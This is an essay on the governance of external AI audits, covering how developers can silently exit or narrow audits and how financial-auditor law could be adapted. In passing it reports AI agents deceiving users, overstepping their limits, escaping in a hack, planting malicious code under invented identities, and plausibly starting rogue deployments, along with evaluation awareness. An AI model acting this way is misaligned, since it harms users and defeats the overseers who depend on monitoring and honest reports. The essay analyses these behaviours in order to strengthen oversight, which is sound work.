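An independent party with its own power to enforce avoids more of these problems, because it can act without having lost a fee. Congress has given the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, the power to require companies to accept conditions on a deal. A former CFIUS negotiator writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable,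 monitorable and enforceable. An AI developer could give a trustee some of that power by making it a full party to the audit contract, so that the developer would need the trustee's consent to end the contract. This is probably the strongest private remedy, but it is available only if the developer agrees to it at the start, when the developer has most of the bargaining power.

### Whether voluntary commitments are unenforceable

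The same former negotiator objects that the signatories of the White House Accord "believe" each company "should" adopt its controls, words that a government lawyer would strike from any CFIUS agreement. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, also dismissed the accord, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The critics are right as a matter of contract, since nobody could sue on the accord to make a company hire an auditor.

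The answer is different under consumer law, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*, the FTC looks for a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters, and half-truths count. When seven AI companies made similar pledges at the White House in 2023, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argued that the FTC could enforce them. The FTC had brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a scheme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC also judges the overall impression a statement leaves, so a few evasive words may not protect a company that told the public it submits to outside testing.

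The Safe Harbor cases concerned false claims about what companies were already doing. A broken promise about the future is harder to challenge as deceptive unless the company never meant to keep it or continued to present itself as keeping it. Section 5 therefore does not require a developer to keep its auditor. A developer that announces the end of its audit programme and takes down its pledge has done little that section 5 forbids, but one that quietly shuts its auditor out and leaves the pledge on its website faces much greater legal risk.

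That protection depends on the FTC, because private citizens cannot sue under section 5, and a first offence usually leads to an order rather than a fine. Kelley Drye concedes that the 2023 pledges were loosely worded and that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have tested the theory less than the number of cases suggests. A company would also argue that nobody picks a chatbot because of who audits its maker. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, objected on related grounds to the FTC's plan to police biased AI answers, arguing that the major providers may not have made the kind of statement a deception case requires. The objection is weaker here because audit pledges are more specific than general claims of accuracy, and the FTC's policy is to presume that express claims and claims about safety are important to consumers.

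The Trump administration has told the FTC to review past orders that burden AI, but the agency still pursues false claims about AI products, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed that the agency subpoenaed both companies in October over possible breaches of consumer protection law. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it asked for marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards. An investigator would compare the two sets of documents to look for gaps between what the companies promised and what they did.

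States have similar laws and have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI in June, asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and eight more states followed on 14 October. Those cases mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users. California's suit, filed on 16 November, is more relevant to audits. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI answered that every major lab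 faces the same problem and that it has published technical and independent reports on the hack.

No court has ruled on these claims. The published accounts describe assurances about safety and oversight, and none describes a case over a broken promise of outside audit. A win for California would still help a future plaintiff in such a case, because it would show that a court will hold a developer to its public statements about its internal controls.

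### Once a developer sells shares

Investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, over a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor. They must show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the statement caused their loss. The rule covers private share sales, but a public listing adds many more investors and a stricter duty of accuracy in the offering documents. OpenAI is preparing to go public, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. British investors have comparable claims over prospectuses, and over later company reports if they can prove that managers knew a statement was false or were reckless about its truth.

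General talk of values rarely supports such a claim. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California threw out a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, because the code only set out what the company hoped its people would do. Concrete claims about safety work are riskier. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a federal judge in Texas allowed BP's investors to pursue claims over what the company had said about its progress on safety reforms. If an AI developer says "We value outside scrutiny", the statement resembles the ethics code, while "METR reviews our monitoring before each release" resembles BP's statements.

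A listed developer that never mentioned its auditor to investors could probably drop the auditor without telling them. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a pure omission does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements, although a half-truth does. If the developer had described the audit in its annual report, it would have to remove the description the following year or risk a claim for repeating a statement that was no longer true, and analysts who compared the two reports could notice that the auditor had gone.

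## Exits that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can notice that an audit arrangement has ended only if they knew it existed. In early 2026, METR assessed four of the largest AI developers under terms that let any of them leave without the public finding out. METR later disclosed those terms and explained why it had offered them, so the case shows why an auditor that wants openness might still agree to keep a developer's exit secret.

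### METR's pilot with four developers

Most of METR's earlier assessments were of a single model around the time of its release. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR wanted to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public judgement on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

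According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that companies told it privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. METR ran its own tests as well, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

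METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have kept it running if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which ran to more than 300 pages according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which gave METR more independence than it had under some of its earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made small corrections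 and additions in response.

The right to leave was much more generous to the companies. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not tell the public. Approval came after the private report, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment before deciding whether to stay, which is when a developer with a bad result would most want to leave. In contract terms, this is termination for convenience with no notice period.

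A company could also deal with an awkward passage without leaving, by redacting or anonymising any non-public information about itself. METR noted the redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says some interesting supporting detail was removed this way without any note.

METR says its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

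All four named companies stayed in the pilot until the end, even though the report was fairly uncomfortable. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived their users or overstepped their limits, and that the quality of the companies' monitoring varied. This is some evidence that the option to leave did not ruin the pilot. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the report did not compare companies, so a bad finding reflected on the whole industry and no single company had much to gain by leaving.

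The terms would also have let a fifth company join, read its private report and withdraw without public notice. There is no sign that one did. METR could reassure readers by announcing when nobody has left, but then its silence after a later round would reveal an exit it had promised to conceal. An auditor that promises to keep exits secret therefore also has to avoid saying when everyone stayed.

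### Declining the next test

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A company that disliked the first round could decline the second. Pre-release testing works the same way, because the developer must decide for each new model whether to let the tester in.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to test before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

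AISI lost an early look at a Claude model and a chance to influence its safeguards before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic had previously given government researchers models at several stages of development, internal security information and early versions of its safeguards, and had changed its defences in response to what they found. AISI can still find flaws in a model after release, but by then customers are using it.

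Anthropic did not explain the decision. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, the previous model. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic may have been avoiding a critic, or it may have been reluctant to run such tests again before it had tightened its controls.

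Another explanation is political. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep models launched on 22 September from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. This policy might also explain the case of Mythos 5.1, but AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time, perhaps because American testers had already finished with it.

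The British government said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* proposed waiting for the next launch to see whether skipping the tests was a single decision or a policy. That launch came three weeks later but did little to answer the question, because Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly received the same request from the White House. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI later let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

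Other testers cannot fully fill the gap. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on its release day, 22 September, so Anthropic had not shut out every outsider. But Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who led the work on assurance levels, called the Mythos decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, the American government's testing unit. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* also reported that CAISI's ability to share findings with the public was in question. A developer that moves from AISI to CAISI could truthfully say that a government still tests its models, even though the public might learn less.

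The public learned of the decision about Mythos 5.1 because people familiar with it spoke to a newspaper. Neither Anthropic nor AISI announced it. If those people had not spoken, the only sign would have been a missing AISI evaluation, which readers might have attributed to a delay.

### When narrowed access amounts to termination

A developer can also keep the auditor but make the audit useless, for instance by supplying an old version of the model or stopping staff from answering questions. The contract stays in force, and nobody has to announce anything.

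Employment law has faced the same problem for decades, since an employer who wants to avoid dismissing someone can make the job impossible instead. Under the doctrine of constructive dismissal, a court treats a worker who resigns for that reason as dismissed. English courts ask whether the employer seriously breached the contract. In *Western Excavating v Sharp* (1978), a man short of money resigned because his employer refused him early holiday pay. He lost because the employer had been ungenerous but had not broken the contract. American courts ask instead whether conditions were so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt compelled to resign.

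*Potter v. New Brunswick Legal Aid Services Commission* (2015) is a closer parallel to the position of an auditor who has a contract and an office but no logs to read. The commission suspended its executive director indefinitely without giving him a reason. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the commission had constructively dismissed him, even though he was still receiving full pay.

A workable test for audits would have three parts. Narrowed access should count as termination if:

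- the developer withholds access that the agreement lists,
- a competent auditor could not answer a question within the agreed scope without that access, and
- the developer has not restored it, or supplied an adequate substitute, within ten working days of a written complaint.

The written list prevents disputes over whether a favour has become a right. Developers would offer fewer favours if each one did. The loss of access must also leave the auditor unable to answer a question in the audit's scope, which excludes inconveniences such as a slower login. This test should apply to the combined effect of several restrictions, because a developer is more likely to narrow access gradually than all at once. English courts can similarly treat a series of small acts as one serious breach.

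The ten days give the developer a chance to correct mistakes. In the Hugging Face investigation, a written complaint about the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts would have started the ten-day period, and delivery of the fuller set of transcripts would have ended it.

Agreements should give developers more leeway in security emergencies. After AISI's August findings, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. An agreement could allow such a pause if the developer gives a reason and a restart date, and treat it as termination if it lasts longer than, say, thirty days. The reason should not excuse an indefinite pause, since the auditor cannot look inside the model to check whether the reason is good.

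An employee normally has to resign promptly and may lose the claim by working on for too long and appearing to accept the new conditions, but an auditor should not lose its protection that way. METR has admitted that its wish to keep good relationships affected how hard it pushed, and other auditors probably feel the same pressure. The complaint should therefore go to the developer and, at the same time, to its board committee or another named outsider. If the deadline passes, whatever the agreement requires on termination, including any public notice, should follow automatically, even if the auditor would rather stay and hope conditions improve.

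This test would not have helped AISI with Mythos 5.1 unless Anthropic had promised it access to each new model. When an auditor evaluates models repeatedly, the agreement would have to list access to future releases.

### What outsiders can infer from an exit

The value of knowing about an exit depends on how often developers with something to hide leave, compared with everyone else. Nobody has good figures for this, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose that 10% of audits uncover something serious, and that developers leave in 60% of those cases and in 15% of the others. Out of 1,000 audits:

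| | Developer leaves | Developer stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No serious problem | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| All audits | 195 | 805 | 1,000 |

Of the 195 developers that leave, 60 have a serious problem. An outsider who sees a developer leave should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it has a serious problem from 10% to about 31%. If the developer stays to the end, the outsider should lower that estimate from 10% to about 5%.

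A silent exit removes the first of these signals. Someone who never knew about the audit still estimates a 10% chance of serious problems, although the true figure for a developer that has just left is 30%. Someone who knows that half of all developers start audits, but not which ones, can infer a little from a missing report. If developers that never join have serious problems at the usual rate of 10%, the chance for any developer without a report is about 13%, which is too small a difference to act on.

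In this example, 135 of the 195 visible exits have nothing to do with a serious problem, so a regulator that treated every exit as an admission would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The reason for an exit can change the inference completely. If the White House asks every developer to withhold new models from AISI, safe and unsafe models miss the test at the same rate, and outsiders can infer nothing about a model's safety from the exit. If an auditor had just reported a failing safeguard, a 31% chance of a serious problem might be far too low. A public notice should therefore include the developer's reason and let the auditor dispute it, much as securities rules require when a listed American company drops its financial auditor.

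### What it takes to make a developer stay

Visibility also changes whether the developer leaves at all. Suppose the developer cares only about money, and compares its gain from leaving with what leaving will cost. It stays if

*exit payment + (chance of exposure × reputational loss) ≥ gain from leaving.*

A developer might gain from ending its commitment to an auditor by launching a model on time instead of fixing it first, but its reputation suffers if the public learns of the exit. If the gain is $120 million and the reputational loss is $200 million, for example, the payment needed to deter the exit depends on how likely outsiders are to find out.

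| Chance of exposure | Expected reputational loss | Exit payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 120 |
| 30% | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 120 | 0 |
| 100% | 200 | 0 |

Each ten-point rise in the chance that outsiders learn of an exit reduces the exit payment needed to keep the developer from leaving by 20. At a 60% chance, no payment is needed. A duty to announce the exit raises the chance to 100%, which makes the developer's expected loss from leaving 80 more than is needed to keep it. The developer loses nothing from this duty unless it leaves. The duty also avoids the legal limits on large exit payments and the incentive such payments give an auditor to get itself dismissed.

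Even certain exposure won't stop a developer from leaving if a finding threatens a major launch and the gain from leaving is 300, unless the developer must also pay 100. Public notice would therefore keep developers in place after moderately bad findings but could fail after the worst ones.

The reputational loss also depends on what the public infers. A respectable excuse, such as a government request or a security scare, reduces the loss, so a developer that wants to leave has reason to wait for one. Being caught concealing an exit might also do more damage than announcing it. A developer confident in its excuse may prefer to announce, while one without an excuse has to weigh the chance of a leak. In the Mythos 5.1 case a newspaper had the story within ten days, but the decision concerned a government institute and a well-known model. An exit from a private pilot like METR's would involve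 fewer people and would probably be much less likely to leak.

### Whether silent exit is worth the price

The argument for silent exit is that companies might otherwise refuse to join. A company asked to open its internal models to a new kind of assessment cannot know what the auditor will find or how the press will report a disagreement. If leaving would embarrass it, staying out is the safest choice. METR says it offered the option of silent exit for the sake of its relationships, in a process with no established template. It has not said that any company insisted on the option.

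Silent withdrawal also has a benefit that the inference above leaves out. A company that withdraws after reading its private report may still fix the problems the auditor found, and it would not have had those findings if it had never joined.

Whether to allow silent exit depends on how many companies a public notice rule would keep from joining. Suppose 100 companies would join with silent exit. Ten have serious problems, and under the earlier assumptions six of those leave and four stay until the report. Suppose a notice rule would cut the share leaving from 60% to 20%. If all 100 companies still joined, eight of the ten would stay. If only 50 joined, five would have serious problems and four would stay, the same number as with silent exit. Under these assumptions, silent exit is better only if the notice rule would keep out more than half the companies, which means at least three in a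 pilot of four.

That calculation favors the notice rule by assuming that the companies driven away are no worse than the rest. Companies that know they have problems would be the first to refuse audits, and if enough of them did, the rule could lead to fewer audits that find fewer problems, while the worst cases went unexamined. But the calculation also ignores the value of the exits that outsiders would see.

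METR may well have been right to offer silence about departures in February 2026. Four companies gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had previously received, and a refusal by any of them would have damaged the first attempt at an industry-wide assessment. The case for silence is weaker in a second round. The Hugging Face hack has since made outside scrutiny more valuable to developers, Anthropic has accepted METR's right to dispute redactions in public, and OpenAI has let Transluce publish the access requests that OpenAI refuses. Companies that accept this kind of disclosure have less reason to object if an auditor also reports that they have left.

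A compromise would let companies withdraw silently only until they receive the auditor's private report. Outsiders should usually learn less from an exit before that point, because the company has not yet seen the auditor's conclusions. If a company withdrew after receiving the report, the auditor would have to disclose the exit, its date, and both sides' reasons. Some companies will know about their own problems before the auditor does and leave early, so the rule would miss them. Publishing an anonymous count of early exits could help, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had left.

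## Dismissing an auditor and resigning as one

Listed companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, much as AI developers choose theirs. A financial auditor examines a company's yearly accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they are fair. A bad opinion can frighten lenders and investors, so a company that expects one has a reason to look for a different auditor first. The United States mainly requires companies to disclose a change of auditor. The European Union restricts the grounds for dismissing one, and Britain leaves the decision to shareholders but lets the auditor address them before they vote.

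### What an American company must disclose

An American company can dismiss its auditor at any time without giving grounds. At listed companies the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives the decision to the audit committee, a group of independent directors, because managers should not choose who checks their own accounts. Once an auditor leaves, several duties follow:

1. Within four business days, the company reports the change under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for news that cannot wait for the next regular report. The deadline is the same for a dismissal and a resignation, according to the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American markets.
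2. In that report the company gives the information that Item 304 of Regulation S-K demands, including who ended the relationship, whether the auditor's last two yearly reports contained a bad opinion, and any disagreements between the two sides.
3. The company shows the former auditor this account and asks for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with it. The company must publish the letter within ten business days of filing the report. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should say so, SEC staff advise.
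4. If the company files nothing, the audit firm must report its own departure within 30 days, according to the PCAOB's *Form 3 Reportable Events*. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers and inspects audit firms.

Because of the fourth step, even a company willing to break the rules would find it hard to part with its auditor quietly. An AI developer's auditor has no such duty, and its contract may forbid it to speak.

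Item 304 defines a disagreement broadly, as a difference over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the two sides had not settled it. The company must disclose disagreements from the last two financial years, including those later resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. Under SEC staff guidance, a company that had none must say so expressly. Under the same guidance, a company whose auditor warned of a serious weakness in its financial controls must disclose that warning when the auditor leaves, even if it has already fixed the weakness.

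Applied to AI, that last rule would stop a developer from avoiding disclosure by fixing a problem before dismissing the auditor who found it. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a developer's monitoring misses most sabotage attempts, and the developer repairs the monitoring in May and dismisses the auditor in June. Under a rule like Item 304, the public would learn about the March finding and could ask whether the auditor had checked the repair. Smaller problems would stay private, since the SEC's guidance requires disclosure of a "material weakness" but not usually of a lesser deficiency.

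Two other parts of Item 304 deal with companies that shop for a favourable opinion. If the company asked the new auditor beforehand how it would treat a particular transaction, or what opinion it might give, the company must generally disclose the consultation. If the company disagreed with the old auditor and then accounts for a similar transaction differently under the new one, it must describe the disagreement and say how the old auditor's method would have changed the figures. This second rule applies through the financial year after the change.

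Neither Form 8-K nor Regulation S-K requires a company to say why it changed auditors, and companies often leave the reason out, according to the law firm Sidley's *Down for the Account*. A company that dismisses a strict auditor before any formal disagreement arises can file a short report that gives the auditor nothing to dispute.

### Proper grounds and fixed terms in the European Union

Under Article 38 of Directive 2006/43/EC, EU member states must ensure that a company can dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds. A difference of opinion over accounting treatment or audit procedure is not a proper ground. The current text, as reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, also excludes disputes over sustainability reporting and the checks on it. The directive leaves national law to define proper grounds, such as an auditor's loss of independence.

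The company and the auditor must also both tell the public oversight authority about any dismissal or resignation during the term and explain it adequately, even if the public does not hear their explanations. At banks, insurers and listed companies, shareholders with at least 5% of the votes or capital can ask a court to dismiss the auditor on proper grounds, and national law can let the authority do the same. This guards against the opposite danger, that managers want to keep an auditor who should be dismissed.

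A rule limiting the grounds for dismissal protects an auditor only until its term ends, because the company can then decline to reappoint it without dismissing it. For the same listed companies, banks and insurers, Article 17 of Regulation 537/2014 sets a minimum first term of one year, though countries can require more. In Belgium the term is three years and renewable, according to the Institute of Registered Auditors' *Opinion 2019/10* (2019). A Belgian auditor that reports unwelcome findings in its first year should therefore have two more years in the job, while one on a one-year term may be replaced within months.

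Article 17 also limits how long an auditor can serve the same company, because auditors who depend on a client for decades may stop challenging it. The normal maximum is ten years. Countries may allow up to 20 if the company puts the work out to public tender, or 24 if it appoints two auditors to work jointly. After reaching the limit, the firm may not audit the company again for four years. The partners who lead the audit must normally be replaced after seven years, even if the firm remains.

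### Shareholders and the departing auditor's statement in Britain

Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's shareholders can remove its auditor by a simple majority at any time, but only at a meeting and with 28 days' notice of the proposal. The auditor can write a reply, which the company must send to shareholders if it arrives in time. Otherwise the auditor can have it read out at the meeting. A court can block the reply if the auditor is abusing the right of reply to publicise defamatory material.

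Britain lets shareholders enforce the European rule that auditors can be dismissed only on proper grounds. If a majority removes an auditor over a disagreement about accounting treatment or audit procedure, section 994 treats the removal as unfairly prejudicial to some of the members, who can ask a court for a remedy.

Under section 519, an auditor leaving a listed company, a bank or an insurer must always give the company a written statement of its reasons, whether it resigned, was voted out or reached the end of its term. The company has 14 days to send the statement to shareholders or ask a court to block it. Unless the company goes to court, the auditor also files the statement with the public register of companies. An auditor that fails to provide the statement commits an offence. Auditors of other companies can leave for certain routine reasons without giving a statement.

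The British statement must give the auditor's own explanation of its departure, which an American filing can omit. A similar duty would suit AI audits, where the developer usually controls more of the information than the auditor does. But an auditor hoping for work from other clients may write something bland.

### How a successor learns what its predecessor found

A new auditor that doesn't know about past problems may accept explanations that the old one rejected. PCAOB standards therefore require the new auditor to question the old one before making a final decision to accept the work. It must ask about management's honesty, disagreements, signs of fraud, and the old auditor's understanding of why the company changed auditors. The conversation requires the company's permission, and a refusal is a warning sign. Under Item 304, the company must also disclose whether it has let the old auditor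 fully answer the new one's questions about any reported disagreement.

European law gives the company less control over what a new auditor can see. The old auditor must give the new one access to all relevant information about the company and its most recent audit. At listed companies, banks and insurers, this includes the detailed reports the old auditor wrote for the audit committee in earlier years.

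AI auditors have no comparable duty, and their confidentiality terms may prevent a handover. If Anthropic replaced METR, the new auditor could read METR's published reviews but would not necessarily see its private notes, unfinished tests or unanswered requests for access. Anthropic could share what it holds, but the new auditor would then be relying on the company it audits to disclose its own weaknesses.

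Handing over everything would also cause trouble, because AI auditors often keep their test questions secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them. Each extra copy makes a leak more likely. The new auditor most urgently needs the list of open findings, the evidence behind each one, and a record of what the developer refused to show. The outgoing auditor could pass these on without giving away its tests.

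### Whether companies escape bad opinions by changing auditors

Early research suggested that companies don't get better audit opinions by changing auditors. Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, studied American companies in the 1970s. Companies that had received a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts with reservations, were more likely to change auditors. But those that changed were no more likely to receive a clean opinion the following year than those that kept their auditor.

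That comparison can mislead, because companies that change auditors may be in worse condition than those that stay. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, tried to correct for this using listed British companies from the late 1980s and early 1990s. He first used companies' finances, past opinions and choice of auditor to estimate how likely each was to receive a bad opinion. He then estimated that chance for the choice the company had not made, and calculated

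*S = chance of a bad opinion after switching − chance of a bad opinion after staying.*

If S is negative, the company can expect a better opinion by switching. The test is whether companies with a lower S really do switch more often. An invented example with 100 companies shows why the method matters:

| | Companies | Bad opinions received | Bad opinions if they had chosen the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
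| Switched auditor | 10 | 7 (70%) | 9 (90%) |
| Kept auditor | 90 | 54 (60%) | 63 (70%) |

Companies that switched auditors received bad opinions more often than those that stayed, but they were weaker companies and would have received bad opinions even more often from their old auditors. Switching lowered their chance of a bad opinion by 20 percentage points. It would have raised that chance by 10 points for the companies that stayed, so they were right to stay if all they wanted was a good opinion.

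Lennox found that British companies tended to keep or replace their auditor depending on which choice gave them the better predicted opinion, and he concluded that opinion-shopping worked. The result depends on a prediction nobody can check, so it would be wrong if auditors knew something about the companies that switched that their accounts did not show. It also shows why rules about dismissal cover only part of the problem, since a company can benefit from keeping a lenient auditor and then has no change to announce.

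Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, applied the same approach to American auditors' opinions on companies' financial controls. They found successful opinion shopping mainly in cities where audit firms competed hard for clients. They also found some evidence that competition mattered more when companies dismissed their auditors late in the reporting period, when they can usually guess what the auditor will say.

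A developer with only a few credible auditors to choose from has little chance to shop for a favorable opinion, although those auditors may be afraid of losing it as a client. If dozens of firms with uneven standards enter the market, each will be easier to replace. Agreements should make it hardest to dismiss an auditor in the weeks before it reports.

### Refusing an opinion and resigning

An auditor that cannot get enough evidence to judge a company's accounts can issue a disclaimer, a formal statement that it is unable to give an opinion. International auditing standards reserve this for cases where the missing evidence could hide serious and widespread problems. If managers withheld the evidence, the auditor should ask them to stop and then tell the board. If that fails, it should normally resign where the law allows, or disclaim an opinion if it must stay.

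A resignation can attract much more attention. Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer on 24 October 2024, before finishing that year's audit. It wrote that it could no longer rely on what the company's management and audit committee told it. Investors learned of this four business days later, on 30 October, when the company published it, and the shares fell by about a third. A special committee later reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct. A new auditor, BDO, approved the accounts in February 2025 but gave an adverse opinion on the company's financial controls. The resignation turned out to be weaker evidence against the company than many investors had assumed.

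American law also bars an auditor from resigning to avoid reporting a serious illegal act. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that finds such an act, and sees that senior managers have not dealt with it, must report to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its report, whether or not it resigns. SEC rules normally keep these reports confidential. Under the same rules, such a report does not replace the former auditor's letter, according to the text on FindLaw.

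### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest case of an AI auditor declining to give an opinion came in February 2026, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's tests and risks. The card includes a statement that the auditor, Apollo Research, co-wrote and endorsed. Apollo received one early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, and found no "egregious misalignment" in its preliminary tests. But the model's written reasoning often contained statements that it was being tested.

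Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so its good behaviour shows little about what it would do elsewhere. Apollo believed it could not learn much without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment "at this stage". According to the statement, readers should not treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

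That was probably the right decision. Apollo could truthfully have reported that it had found no egregious misalignment, but many readers would have taken that as a pass. The UK AI Security Institute, which faced the same difficulty, instead published results on whether the model would sabotage safety research and warned that evaluation awareness complicated them. Both approaches are honest, but someone summarising the results can more easily leave out a warning than a refusal.

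Evaluation awareness alone does not explain the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a web page that lists its assessments, shows that Apollo reported findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 despite the model's strong evaluation awareness. It also reported findings in May 2026 on Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. The stated reason for Opus 4.6 also included time, and the page dates that entry to 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first had access. It is unclear from the statement whether Apollo asked for longer. This would matter in a financial audit, because an auditor has to treat a limit imposed by the client more seriously than one that nobody chose.

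*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the system card buried Apollo's result as "a procedural footnote" when it should have been an alarm. The criticism of the presentation is unfair, since Anthropic gave the statement its own section and printed Apollo's reasoning. The complaint about consequences is stronger. The SEC generally does not accept a disclaimer in place of an audit opinion, so an American listed company that receives one cannot properly file its yearly accounts, whereas Anthropic could still release its model after Apollo's statement.

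Apollo's page lists four later models, three from OpenAI and one from Meta, the latest in July 2026, but no later Claude model. Anthropic had written in the system card that it was still interested in testing with Apollo. The gap might be due to Apollo's workload or a decision by either side, and the list doesn't show which. If AI audits had a rule like section 519, Apollo would have to explain why the work stopped.

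An auditor that leaves after gaining access should announce its exit publicly if its reasons concern the evidence, the developer's honesty or restrictions on its work. An auditor that refuses a job before seeing anything confidential need not announce it, because the refusal may reflect only price or staffing. If an auditor leaves because of a security flaw that attackers could exploit, it can announce that it left over an unresolved safety concern and give the details privately to the board or a government institute. Section 10A similarly separates the auditor's confidential report from its public letter.

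### Few auditors, no licence and no vote

Europe's minimum terms for auditors would carry over to AI easily. A one-year term would have covered both Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so the developer could not have dropped the auditor between the two over a bad report on the first. Maximum terms fit less well while so few organisations can do the work. METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a four-year ban after a long engagement might force a developer to hire someone less able. Rotating the people who lead the work would reduce familiarity while letting the developer keep its auditor. For staff who share an office with the developer's employees, rotation should probably happen well before seven years.

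AI auditing's lack of a licensing body is harder to fix. In May 2024 the SEC barred the audit firm BF Borgers after finding that it had deliberately failed to follow auditing standards and issued fraudulent reports. Its clients had to find a new registered auditor for any later filing that needed one. If the PCAOB revokes a firm's registration, companies generally need a new audit of any accounts the firm audited before they can use them in future filings, according to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*. AI auditing has no official register from which a bad auditor could be removed, so a developer can replace a demanding auditor with almost any firm that calls itself independent.

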